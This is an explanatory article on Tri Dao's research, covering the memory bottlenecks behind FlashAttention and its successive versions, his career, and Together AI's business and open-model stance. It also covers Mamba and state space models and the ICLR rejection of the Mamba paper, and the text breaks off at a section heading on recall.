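# Tri Dao on efficient attention, new architectures and the pace of AI progress

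## Tri Dao's career and the memory problem behind his research

Tri Dao is a computer scientist who works on making AI models cheaper to train and run. He led the work on FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, the central operation in language models. With Albert Gu, he created Mamba, a model design that doesn't use attention. He is chief scientist of Together AI, a company that runs openly available models for paying customers, and joined the Princeton faculty in 2024.

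Dao's opinions on where AI is heading carry weight mostly because so much of the field runs on his code. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists PyTorch, Microsoft's DeepSpeed and Nvidia's Megatron-LM among the software frameworks that had adopted FlashAttention by 2024, and Meta and OpenAI among the organisations using it. He has also spent years on designs that might make FlashAttention unnecessary, so he has a stake in both outcomes. Both lines of work address the same practical problem, which is that a modern AI chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs.

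### What attention computes, and where the time goes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, a design from 2017 that stacks attention layers and ordinary neural-network layers. Attention compares every token with other tokens and gives each one a weighted average of the others' contents.

To do this the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. With N tokens and d numbers in each list, these stack up into three matrices, Q, K and V, each with N rows and d columns. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, write the calculation in three steps:

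S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

Each entry of S is a score for how well one token's query matches another token's key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the values.

The problem is the size of S and P. Each has N rows and N columns, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of entries. At 1,024 tokens, S has about a million entries, sixteen times as many as Q if d is 64. At 100,000 tokens, it has ten billion, which take up 20 GB at 2 bytes each. A layer runs several copies of the operation side by side, called attention heads, and each head has its own S and P.

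These calculations run on GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of operations in parallel. A program that runs on a GPU and carries out one operation, or several fused together, is a kernel. It loads its inputs from memory, computes, and writes the result back. A GPU has two kinds of memory that matter here. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is the large main store. SRAM is a small, fast store on the chip itself, right beside the units that do the arithmetic. On Nvidia's A100, the chip Dao and colleagues used for their examples, the figures are roughly these:

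| A100 memory | Capacity | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 40 GB (80 GB in a larger version) | about 1.5 TB/s |
| SRAM | about 20 MB (192 KB in each of 108 processors) | about 19 TB/s |

SRAM is about thirteen times faster than HBM and two thousand times smaller. A standard implementation of attention repeatedly moves its largest matrices to and from HBM. One kernel writes S to HBM, the next reads S and writes P, and a third reads P. The softmax does only a few operations on each number it loads, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of that step. Engineers call such an operation memory-bound. A large matrix multiplication is usually the opposite, compute-bound, because it reuses each number many times after loading it.

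This is an old problem in computer science. In Latent Space's *FlashAttention 2*, a podcast interview from July 2023, Dao compared it to one banks had in the 1980s, when they needed to sort a day's transactions overnight using slow disks and a little fast memory. Researchers designed sorting algorithms around the gap between the two. Dao expected the gap between SRAM and HBM in GPUs to last because SRAM has to share the small area next to the compute units, while HBM sits off the chip and has room to grow.

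Memory causes a second difficulty once a model starts writing. A transformer generates its output one token at a time, a process known as decoding, and each new token's query has to meet the keys of all the tokens before it. Recomputing those keys and values at every step would be wasteful, so the system stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size is easy to work out. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. Each token needs both a key and a value, so it takes up

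2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes.

A text of 100,000 tokens then needs about 13 GB of cache. Three such texts would nearly fill a 40 GB A100, leaving almost no room for the model itself. The GPU also reads the whole cache for each token it generates, which takes nearly 9 milliseconds at 1.5 TB/s. That alone limits a single conversation of this length to about 114 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. In the interview, Dao complained that the cache reduces throughput by taking up memory that a server could otherwise use to handle more requests at once. Mamba is attractive because it keeps a summary of fixed size instead.

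### From fast matrices to approximate attention

Dao arrived at Stanford in 2012 planning to become an economist, but switched to mathematics after taking a few maths classes in the first week. He left in 2016 with a mathematics degree and a master's in computer science. He spent that summer as a quantitative researcher at the trading firm Citadel Securities, then returned to Stanford in September for a PhD under Christopher Ré and Stefano Ermon.

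His first papers were theoretical and concerned kernels in an unrelated sense of the word, functions that measure how similar two data points are. In *Gaussian Quadrature for Kernel Features* (2017), he, Christopher De Sa and Ré approximated these functions with a deterministic rule from numerical integration instead of random sampling. In *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2019), he and colleagues showed that training on altered copies of the data, such as rotated images, acts roughly like averaging over the copies while penalising the model for treating them differently.

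Dao's work towards attention began with the question of which matrices have a fast multiplication algorithm, which he admits seemed to have nothing to do with AI. Multiplying an ordinary N × N matrix by a vector takes N² multiplications. A few well-known matrices, most notably the Fourier transform, need far fewer because they have a regular pattern that an algorithm can exploit. Mathematicians call such matrices structured. Many of these fast algorithms amount to multiplying by a sequence of very sparse matrices. In *Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations* (2019), Dao, Gu and colleagues used this fact and had a program learn the entries of the sparse matrices from data.

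A dense matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has 1,048,576 parameters, while a butterfly version has 20,480, because it has ten factors with two non-zero entries in each row. Their general-purpose code was slower than the specialised implementations for particular transforms, but it came within a factor of three to five, which is respectable for such general code.

Such savings are hard to achieve in practice, partly because GPUs fetch memory in contiguous chunks and work best when multiplying dense blocks, while a butterfly matrix has only a few non-zero entries, which are scattered. Dao's next designs gave up some of the savings to suit the chip. Pixelated Butterfly (2022), which he led with Beidi Chen, gathers the non-zero entries into small dense blocks and replaces the long chain of factors with a sum. *Monarch* (2022), by Dao, Chen and colleagues, keeps the product but uses only two factors,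 each made of dense blocks along the diagonal, with a fixed reordering of the entries between them. For the same 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, each factor has 32 blocks of 32 × 32 numbers, so the pair needs 65,536 parameters. That is more than three times as many as the butterfly needs, but a GPU can process them as a batch of ordinary small matrix multiplications. In Imbue's *Tri Dao, Stanford*, an interview from his time as a PhD student, Dao said that sparsity had become more useful as people began to design it for the hardware. He has continued to work on structured matrices, and his *Publications* lists a 2026 paper that applies them to state space models, the family that includes Mamba.

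Researchers also tried to replace attention's N × N matrix with something smaller, mainly in two ways. Sparse methods compute the scores for some pairs of tokens and treat the rest as zero, which works when a few tokens take most of the weight. Low-rank methods replace the matrix with the product of two thin ones, and they do better when the weight is spread out. *Scatterbrain* (2021), by Chen, Dao and colleagues, added the two together. It uses a low-rank estimate of the whole matrix and a sparse term that corrects the largest entries, subtracting the low-rank estimate at those positions so that nothing is counted twice.

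The team compared Scatterbrain with Robust PCA, a slow method for splitting a matrix into a sparse part and a low-rank part, and found it 100,000 times faster, with an approximation error within 20 percent on average. Scatterbrain also had much lower error than Reformer, a sparse method, or Performer, a low-rank one. The team could swap it into BigGAN, an existing image generator, without changing anything else.

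But the people training large models weren't using methods like this, because approximate methods often ran no faster despite doing fewer operations. Dao told Latent Space that he learned this by talking to them, and that the reason surprised him. His background was theoretical, and he had assumed that running time would track the number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Systems researchers had known for years that it didn't, because reading and writing memory also takes time. In attention, memory access took most of the time.

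In a post about its kernel engineers, Together AI (2026) puts the real gain from earlier sparse and low-rank methods at only 10 percent, but gives no experiment to support the number. Dao and colleagues are more careful in the FlashAttention paper. They report that many approximate methods were no faster than standard attention, but that some, including Linformer, began to overtake even FlashAttention beyond about 1,000 tokens. Approximation could therefore save time on long texts, with some loss of quality, but counting operations was a poor way to predict when it would.

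Dao partly credits his research group at Stanford, Ré's Hazy Research, for the change of direction. Theorists there worked alongside systems builders and people working on applications such as medical imaging or seizure detection. If a method failed on seizure detection, the colleagues working on it told him, whereas a machine-learning researcher might have moved on to a task that suited the method.

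### Together AI and the case for open models

Dao finished his PhD in June 2023 and joined Together AI the next month. According to AI Engineer's *Agents at Scale*, Vipul Ved Prakash, Ce Zhang, Percy Liang and Dao's adviser, Ré, founded the company in 2022. Dao arrived a year later but calls himself a co-founder on his website. His CV gives his title as "Founding Chief Scientist".

He took up his post at Princeton in June 2024, but it is unclear whether he still holds it. The computer science department's current profile, Princeton University's *Tri Dao*, describes him as a visiting research scholar who was "previously an assistant professor". Princeton University still listed him as an assistant professor in April 2026, and his own website did in late November. According to the site, he is taking no new PhD students for autumn 2027.

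Meta released Llama 2 during Dao's first week at Together AI. Anyone could download the language model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and most businesses could use it commercially, which the licence for the first Llama had ruled out. Dao thought the change in licence would matter a great deal. A company that calls a closed model over the internet doesn't know much about what the model is doing or when its owner will alter it. With the weights, the company can train the model further on its own data and run it on its own terms. Dao also told Latent Space that nobody should want decision-making power concentrated in a few companies.

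Dao was less hopeful about data. Meta released Llama 2 without its training dataset, and he saw several reasons why companies would keep withholding theirs. Releasing data brings legal trouble and attracts less attention than releasing a model. The examples that teach a model to follow instructions are expensive because people have to write them, and a company that has paid for them may see them as its advantage over competitors. He wondered whether volunteers might one day build such datasets the way they built Wikipedia, but said he didn't know how that would happen.

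This weakens his argument about power more than he acknowledged. Open weights let a business decide how to run and adapt a model, but the few organisations that can afford to train one still decide what goes into it. Outsiders can't check or repeat those decisions without the data.

Dao also has a financial interest in the question. Together AI charges customers to run open models, so every customer who leaves a closed model is a possible sale. Deutscher (2026), in *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud*, reports that the company was valued at $8.3 billion in a July funding round that Aramco Ventures led and Nvidia joined. In *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026), Together AI claims that open models "have closed the quality gap" and cost 6 to 20 times less. Its one named example, the customer-service firm Decagon, cut its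 inference costs sixfold, at the bottom of that range. The quality claim goes too far, since the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones. Dao's financial interest doesn't make his case for openness insincere, since he was giving his code away before he joined the company and named its openness as a reason for joining.

Dao's website lists fifteen companies that he advises or has invested in, and he asks readers to assume he has a financial stake in all of them. They include Etched, which designs chips specifically for transformers, Cartesia, which builds voice models on state space models, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and is also a Together AI customer. His forecasts about chips, architectures and AI-written code therefore concern areas where he has holdings.

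The research and the business help each other fairly directly. In its post on the kernel engineers, Together AI describes a voice-agent customer who needed the first 64 tokens of a reply in about 100 milliseconds and was getting them in 281. The engineers helped choose a small model and wrote a single kernel that ran the whole model. The time fell to 77 milliseconds, on an older generation of GPU than the customer had been using.

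Much of Dao's own work remains free to use and modify. He and his collaborators maintain two open libraries, flash-attn for FlashAttention and mamba_ssm for Mamba. While writing the FlashAttention paper, he told one of his advisers that the code would matter more than anything else in it, and he kept improving the code after the paper came out. Others have adapted FlashAttention to hardware he didn't write for. AMD's engineers made a version for their GPUs, and the ggml library has one for Macs and ordinary processors. In October 2026 Dao announced FLAT, a set of open-source kernels for training Mamba-2 and related models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which have different bottlenecks from GPUs.

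## FlashAttention: computing exact attention with less memory traffic

For a text of 8,192 tokens, the score matrix S of a single attention head has about 67 million entries, which take up 134 MB at 2 bytes each. This is far more than the SRAM on an A100 can hold, so a standard implementation has to store S in HBM. If d is 64, the inputs Q, K and V and the output O take up only about 1 MB each, so nearly all the traffic comes from intermediate results that the next layer never uses.

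FlashAttention produces the same output without writing S or P to HBM. It is exact in that it evaluates the full attention formula, so its results differ from a standard implementation's only by rounding.

### The 2022 algorithm

The algorithm cuts Q, K and V into blocks of rows that fit in SRAM, a technique called tiling. It loads one block of keys and values, then goes through the queries block by block. For each pairing, it computes a tile of S, turns the scores into weights, multiplies them by the values and adds the result to a running output for those queries. It then discards the tile, which takes up only 32 KB if it holds 128 × 128 scores.

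The softmax is hard to compute tile by tile because each weight depends on a sum over the whole row of scores, and a tile contains only part of that row. Implementations also subtract the row's largest score before taking exponentials to prevent overflow, and finding that score seems to require the whole row too.

Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, had already found a way round this at Nvidia. Their method keeps a running maximum m and a running sum ℓ. When new scores arrive, it updates both:

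m_new = max(m, largest new score)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + the sum of e^(score − m_new) over the new scores

The first factor corrects the old sum for the change of maximum. Suppose a row has the scores 1, 3, 2 and 5, and the kernel sees them in two blocks:

| | Running maximum | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| After (1, 3) | 3 | e^−2 + e^0 = 1.135 |
| After (2, 5) | 5 | e^−2 × 1.135 + e^−3 + e^0 = 1.203 |

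Computing all four at once gives e^−4 + e^−2 + e^−3 + e^0, which is also 1.203. The same correction works for the output. If the four tokens have the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, the first block contributes e^−2 × 10 + 20 = 21.35. The correction shrinks this to 2.89, and the second block adds e^−3 × 30 + 40, for a total of 44.38. Dividing by 1.203 gives 36.88, exactly the weighted average an ordinary softmax would produce.

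Milakov and Gimelshein used the trick to speed up the softmax alone, by up to 1.3 times. They suggested that fusing the softmax with the preceding layer would save another trip to memory, though they expected this to be harder. Dao and colleagues fused it with the matrix multiplications before and after it. Their single kernel loads the blocks, multiplies, applies the softmax, multiplies again and writes out only the result. They had to write it in CUDA, Nvidia's low-level language for GPU programs, because PyTorch gave them too little control over memory.

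In training, after the forward pass computes the model's output, a backward pass works out how to adjust the model. The backward pass needs P again, so a standard implementation keeps P in HBM until then. Besides the output, FlashAttention keeps only two softmax statistics per row, which is 16,384 numbers instead of 67 million in the 8,192-token example. During the backward pass, it rebuilds each tile of S and P in SRAM from the queries and keys. Dao and colleagues also replaced a sum over N numbers in the softmax gradient with a dot product of two rows of d numbers each. Recomputing values to save memory usually slows training, but here it is faster because the GPU can recompute the values sooner than it can fetch them from HBM.

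Exact attention without quadratic memory wasn't new either. In *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, Rabe and Staats (2021) had cut the memory overhead at 16,384 tokens by a factor of 59 for inference and 32 for training. Their code ran about as fast as standard attention, whereas Dao and colleagues report that FlashAttention was two to four times faster. Rabe and Staats aimed to reduce peak memory use, while Dao's team focused on the number of memory reads and writes. FlashAttention also kept one running output, where the earlier method stored a temporary output for every block and combined them at the end.

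### How much traffic it saves

Dao and colleagues worked out how the number of HBM reads and writes grows, ignoring constant factors:

- Standard attention: Nd + N²
- FlashAttention: N²d²/M

Here M is the amount of data that fits in SRAM. The keys and values contain about Nd numbers, so the kernel loads them in roughly Nd/M batches. For each batch it reads all the queries, another Nd numbers, so the total is about (Nd/M) × Nd = N²d²/M, which is the second formula.

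For long texts, FlashAttention therefore moves about d²/M times as much data as standard attention. With 100 KB of SRAM, which holds 50,000 numbers at 2 bytes each, a rough estimate of this fraction is a twelfth when the head size d is 64 and a third when it is 128, so the saving depends heavily on head size. The team also proved that no exact algorithm can improve on this growth rate at every size of SRAM. The proof relies on the extreme case where SRAM can hold all the inputs, so a better algorithm might still exist for the much smaller SRAM on real chips.

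The measurements fit the theory well. On an A100, with the settings of the medium-sized GPT-2 model and 1,024 tokens, the forward and backward passes of attention compared as follows:

| | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| HBM traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Running time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than standard attention but ran almost six times as fast. The standard version moved 40.3 GB, which takes about 27 milliseconds at 1.5 TB/s, so memory traffic explains most of its running time.

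The speedup for training whole models was smaller and depended on the baseline. Training the small GPT-2 on eight A100s took 9.5 days with Hugging Face's code, 4.7 with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 2.7 with FlashAttention, and all three models predicted text equally well. The 1.7-fold speedup over Megatron-LM is probably the fairer measure, because Megatron-LM was better tuned than Hugging Face's code. For BERT-large, which processes only 512 tokens at a time, training time fell from 20.0 to 17.4 minutes.

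The memory saving also let the team train on longer texts. GPT-2 with four times the context took 3.6 days to train, still less than Megatron-LM needed with the shorter context, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 18.2 to 17.5. On Path-X, a test in which a model reads an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and decides whether a line joins two points, earlier transformers had run out of memory or done no better than guessing. A transformer with FlashAttention was the first to beat guessing, though not by much, with 61.4 percent right compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

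### Keeping up with the hardware

After FlashAttention reduced memory traffic, other factors limited its speed. The first version reached only 25 to 40 percent of the A100's maximum arithmetic speed, while a well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90 percent. Dao made three changes in *FlashAttention-2* (2023), a paper he wrote alone.

He began by removing operations that aren't matrix multiplications. The tensor cores on Nvidia's chips are special units for multiplying matrices, and on an A100 they run at up to 312 TFLOP/s (trillion operations a second). Other operations run at 19.5 TFLOP/s, so each one takes as long as 16 operations on the tensor cores. The original algorithm divided the output by the running sum after every block, whereas the new one divides once at the end, as in the example above.

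The next change was to use processors that had been idle. The first version gave each head of each text to one thread block, a group of threads that runs on a single processor, so one long text with 16 heads would use only 16 of the A100's 108 processors. FlashAttention-2 also splits the queries of a single head between processors. Dao credits Phil Tillet, who had already done this in a version written in Triton, a simpler language for GPU kernels.

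Finally, Dao changed how the threads within a block, which run in groups of 32 called warps, share the work. In the first version, each warp handled some of the keys and values, so the warps had to write partial results to SRAM and add them up. In the second, each warp handles some of the queries and computes its own rows of the output, so the warps don't need to combine partial results. Together, the changes roughly doubled the speed, to as much as 230 TFLOP/s, or 73 percent of the A100's maximum.

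On Nvidia's next chip, the Hopper-generation H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35 percent of the maximum speed. It did not use the H100's ability to load data and multiply matrices in the background while other units work. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, including Dao, 2024) assigns some warps to load data and others to compute. It also has two groups of warps take turns, so that one does its softmax while the other uses the tensor cores.

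Taking turns helps because exponentials are slow to compute. An H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations a second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. Attention with a head size of 128 needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications. In one test, alternating the groups raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 TFLOP/s. The finished kernel reached 740 TFLOP/s, or 75 percent of the H100's maximum, and its forward pass was 1.5 to 2 times faster than FlashAttention-2's.

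Shah and colleagues also added a version that uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones and runs at close to 1,200 TFLOP/s. Using so few bits loses accuracy when the data contains occasional very large values, as it does in big models. The team's main remedy is to multiply both Q and K by a random orthogonal matrix R, which spreads a large value over many entries. Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix, (QR)(KR)ᵀ equals QKᵀ and the scores don't change. On artificial data with a few outliers, this and a finer scaling of the numbers made the error 2.6 times smaller than with a simple 8-bit method. The error was still nearly 50 times that of the 16-bit kernel, and the team left the effect on large training runs for later work.

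### FlashAttention-4 and the cost of exponentials

Nvidia's Blackwell generation made the imbalance worse. From the H100 to the B200, the speed of matrix multiplication rose from about 1,000 to 2,250 TFLOP/s, but each processor still computes exponentials and reads from SRAM at the same rates as before. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, including Dao, March 2026) redesigns FlashAttention for these chips.

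They start by counting the clock cycles needed for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with a head size of 128. Each processor on a B200 does 8,192 matrix operations and 16 exponentials per cycle.

- One matrix product: 2 × 128³ ÷ 8,192 = 512 cycles
- The exponentials: 128² ÷ 16 = 1,024 cycles

The forward pass needs two matrix products, QKᵀ and PV, so the products and the exponentials take 1,024 cycles each. A kernel that did one after the other would leave the tensor cores idle half the time. Zadouri and colleagues write in their introduction that exponentials and SRAM traffic take 25 to 60 percent longer than the matrix products. But by their own count, the exponentials take only as long as the products in the forward pass, and SRAM traffic takes 30 percent longer in the backward pass.

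FlashAttention-4 keeps the alternating schedule and also computes some of the exponentials elsewhere on the chip. Any power of two splits into a whole part and a fraction, so 2^−1.5 is 2^−2 × 2^0.5. The whole part is trivial, because computers store numbers with a power of two attached and only have to change it. For the fraction f, the kernel uses a polynomial, with coefficients that the team gives in a blog post also titled *FlashAttention-4*:

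2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For 2^−1.5 this gives 0.35352, and the true value is 0.35355. The polynomial needs only multiplication and addition, so it can run on units that would otherwise be mostly idle. Its largest relative error is about 0.009 percent, far below the 0.4 percent from rounding the result to the 16-bit format anyway. The kernel computes only 10 to 25 percent of the entries this way because the method takes up registers, the small stores that hold the numbers each thread is working on.

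FlashAttention-4 also does less rescaling in the online softmax. Earlier versions rescaled the running output whenever the maximum rose. FlashAttention-4 does so only when the correction would exceed a factor of 256, and otherwise keeps subtracting the old maximum. In the example with scores 1, 3, 2 and 5, it would keep subtracting 3. The running sum would end at 8.892 instead of 1.203 and the running output at 327.95 instead of 44.38, but dividing the output by the sum would still give 36.88. A separate group of warps does the remaining rescaling, so the softmax doesn't have to wait for it.

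SRAM is the bottleneck in the backward pass, where reading and writing it takes 3,328 cycles, while the five matrix products take 2,560. Blackwell lets two thread blocks on neighbouring processors work on one larger product, with each loading only half of one input. This reduces the SRAM time to 2,688 cycles, including the 384 it takes the pair to exchange data. It also halves the number of times thread blocks add their results to a shared total in HBM.

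FlashAttention-4 reached up to 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71 percent of the B200's maximum. Its forward pass was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's closed-source library, and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version. Dao's team has since helped Nvidia's engineers add many of the techniques to cuDNN, and newer versions of the library are about as fast as FlashAttention-4. Nvidia's B300 also computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, which should make the polynomial less useful there.

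| Version | Chip | Best 16-bit speed | Share of chip's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 230 TFLOP/s | 73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 740 TFLOP/s | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 TFLOP/s | 71% |

Attention became seven times faster between FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-4, but so did the chips it ran on. Since 2023, the work has mostly gone into keeping attention at the same share of the chips' maximum speed as Nvidia raises that maximum. This takes effort, since FlashAttention-2 reached only 35 percent of the maximum on an H100.

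### What faster attention does for a whole model

The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that in every version of FlashAttention, both the arithmetic and the HBM traffic still grow quadratically with text length, with a much smaller constant. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the attention arithmetic. Only the memory that attention occupies grows linearly.

A model also spends time on its other layers, which FlashAttention doesn't speed up. If attention takes 30 percent of the running time, doubling its speed reduces the total to 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 of what it was, so the model runs only 1.18 times faster. Even if attention took no time, the speedup would be 1.43 times.

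Dao's training runs for FlashAttention-2 show how much depends on the length of the text. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, he measured these speeds per A100:

| Context | Without FlashAttention | First version | FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 142 TFLOP/s | 189 TFLOP/s | 196 TFLOP/s |
| 8,000 tokens | 72 TFLOP/s | 170 TFLOP/s | 220 TFLOP/s |

The second version improved on the first by 4 percent at the shorter length and 29 percent at the longer one. If it doubled the speed of attention at both lengths, attention had been taking about 7 percent of the time at the shorter length and 45 percent at the longer one. FlashAttention therefore matters most for long texts, where switching from standard attention to the first version brought a much bigger gain than any improvement since.

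### Adoption and the cost in flexibility

Unlike the approximate methods, FlashAttention suited people training large models, because they could switch to it without changing their models. The best evidence of adoption comes from organisations with their own engineers and no reason to favour Dao. By 2024 Nvidia had added an optimised version of FlashAttention-2 to cuDNN, which Shah and colleagues used as a baseline. PyTorch has since built a feature on FlashAttention-4.

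That feature, FlexAttention, addresses a weakness that Dao and colleagues admitted in 2022. Every variation on attention needed a new CUDA kernel, which took a lot of engineering. A researcher may need only three lines to describe a variation, such as having each token attend only to its neighbours or penalising distant tokens, but weeks to make it fast. The kernel also might not work on the next GPU. Nvidia has since changed its GPUs enough that FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on a B200.

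With FlexAttention, the researcher writes those few lines in Python and a compiler produces the kernel. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that more than a thousand code repositories use it. But it has been slower than hand-written kernels. On Hopper chips, FlexAttention originally ran at about 80 percent of FlashAttention-3's speed, and later at only 60 percent, because the hand-written kernel improved faster. The gap was even wider on Blackwell. So users would find a variation that worked, then need an expert to rewrite it.

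Dao's team made this easier by writing FlashAttention-4 in CuTe-DSL, an Nvidia language for writing GPU kernels in Python. Compiling the forward pass takes 2.5 seconds, down from 55 for FlashAttention-3. That is quick enough to build a kernel on demand, so PyTorch's engineers worked with Dao's team to let the compiler insert a user's function into the softmax step. The resulting kernels are 1.2 to 3.2 times faster than FlexAttention's Triton version. PyTorch's engineers also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 64 H100s for 1,000 steps with each version and got about the same final error.

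Some of the old trade-off remains. On Blackwell, the new kernel can skip parts of the score matrix only in blocks of 256 × 128, while the Triton version can skip blocks of 128 × 128. The new kernel also can't train a learnable bias, and it is still slower than cuDNN at the most common pattern, in which each token attends only to earlier ones. It runs only on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, so people with other hardware still have to use the Triton version.

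## Mamba and the search for alternatives to the transformer

In July 2023, the week he released FlashAttention-2, Dao told Latent Space that he was "personally bullish on RNNs". Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) read text one token at a time and summarise it in a fixed-size state, so they have no KV cache that grows with the text. He thought they could have an advantage on very long texts and on servers that process many requests at once. He said that nobody had yet shown either advantage at scale, and that he was perhaps playing both sides by also speeding up attention.

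He was more modest in his interview with Imbue, where he called the work a "contrarian bet". He hoped that in two or three years a new design would have a shot at "not replacing transformer but augmenting transformer in some settings", which is roughly what happened.

Any new design also has to overcome what the researcher Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the chips people already have. Dao told Latent Space that there was a software lottery too. Engineers had spent six years making transformers run fast, so anyone with a recurrent model started far behind. Chip designers then optimise for whatever is popular, which widens the gap. He hoped better compilers would help but saw no clear way out. He had given up on scaling some of his own ideas because they ran badly on GPUs.

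### From HiPPO to Hyena

Dao had been working on fixed-size summaries since 2020 with Albert Gu, then a fellow student of Ré's. Their HiPPO method treats incoming data as a curve and approximates the entire curve so far with a polynomial. It stores only the polynomial's coefficients and updates them with each new value. A year later, linear state-space layers made this update part of a neural network. S4, by Gu, Karan Goel and Ré, then made it fast enough to be practical.

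These state space models, or SSMs, did very well on audio and on the Long Range Arena, a set of long-sequence tests that includes Path-X, but they were worse at text. To improve them on text, Dao and Dan Fu led work in 2022 on H3, which places an SSM between two gates that multiply its signals by values computed from the current token. H3 came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity on a standard text collection. A version that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by one point, and the field later moved toward such hybrids. Hyena, a 2023 design that Dao co-authored, kept the gates but replaced the SSM with a long convolution, a weighted sum over all earlier tokens.

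### How Mamba chooses what to keep

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argue that all these models have the same weakness. An SSM handles each number in a token's representation separately. It keeps a state h_t, which is a short list of numbers, and updates it with the input x_t at each token t:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

It then computes an output from the new state:

y_t = C_t h_t

A_t sets how much of the old state survives, B_t how the new input enters it, and C_t what the layer reads out. In S4 these terms are the same for every token, so the output works out as

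y_t = CB x_t + CAB x_(t−1) + CA²B x_(t−2) + …

The weight on an earlier token depends only on how far back it is, not on its content. Gu and Dao illustrate the problem with a task called selective copying, in which a model must repeat a few coloured tokens scattered at random among blanks. A model with fixed weights can copy tokens from known positions, but it can't skip blanks in unpredictable places.

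Mamba computes B_t, C_t and a step size Δ_t from the current token. A_t varies too, because it equals e^(Δ_t A). In the simplest case, with a single number as the state, A = −1 and B = 1, the update becomes

h_t = e^(−Δ_t) h_(t−1) + (1 − e^(−Δ_t)) x_t

When Δ_t is 3, the new state is 5 percent old state and 95 percent new input. When Δ_t is 0.001, the new state is 99.9 percent old state, and 90 percent of the original remains after a hundred such tokens. A trained model can therefore keep a name through a long digression and overwrite it when another name matters more.

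This makes training harder. With fixed terms, a GPU can work out the weights once and process the whole text in parallel as a convolution. With changing terms, it seems to need each state before it can compute the next, which is what made older RNNs slow to train. Gu and Dao get round this with a parallel scan. For a one-number state, each token applies a rule of the form "multiply by a, then add b", and two such rules in a row make another rule of the same form:

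(a₁, b₁) then (a₂, b₂) = (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂)

The GPU can combine the updates for neighbouring tokens in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on, to compute all the states for 1,024 tokens in ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Older RNNs pass the state through a nonlinear function at every token, so their updates don't combine this way.

The scan alone wasn't fast enough. Jack Cook (2024) points out in *Mamba: The Easy Way* that a plain PyTorch version was slower than FlashAttention-2 at every length and ran out of memory at 128,000 tokens. Gu and Dao solved this with a technique from FlashAttention. Their kernel expands the states only in SRAM and never writes them all to HBM, which made Mamba faster than FlashAttention-2 on long sequences.

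The largest Mamba model had about 3 billion parameters. On common-sense reasoning, it scored four points higher than Pythia, a transformer of the same size, and it also beat a Pythia model with 7 billion parameters. It generated text with five times the throughput of similar-sized transformers. Pythia was a fairly weak baseline, though. Gu and Dao also tested Mamba against a modern transformer recipe, but only up to about 1 billion parameters, and Mamba still did better.

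Mamba-2, from 2024, gave up some of this flexibility to train two to eight times faster. It makes A_t a single number, and *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* shows that the layer then equals (L ∘ CBᵀ)X, where ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. This is attention with C as the queries, B as the keys and X as the values, except that a matrix L of decay factors replaces the softmax. A GPU can therefore process short stretches of text as matrix multiplications on its tensor cores and pass a state from one stretch to the next.

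### Why ICLR rejected Mamba

ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, turned the first Mamba paper down in early 2024. A forum user summarised the reviews in river's *The Rejection of The Mamba Paper at ICLR 2024*. Most of the objections concerned the experiments:

- Gu and Dao hadn't compared Mamba with H3.
- They hadn't run the Long Range Arena.
- Their evidence on language was mostly perplexity and tests without task-specific training, with nothing like summarising long documents.
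- They reported speed but not memory use, and one reviewer thought that training memory still grew quadratically.
- It was unclear whether a model trained on short texts would work on long ones.

Gu and Dao added a comparison with H3 during the review, and Mamba outperformed it. The point about quadratic memory was wrong, since Mamba's training memory grows linearly with sequence length. Testing Mamba on the Long Range Arena would have shown little. *Never Train from Scratch*, a paper at the same conference, found that such benchmarks grossly overstate the differences between architectures because researchers usually train the models on them from random starting values.

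The request for long-document tasks was fair because perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens can be predicted without information from far back in the text. A model can therefore have good perplexity even if it recalls distant text poorly. COLM, a newer conference, accepted the paper later that year.

### Recall and copying

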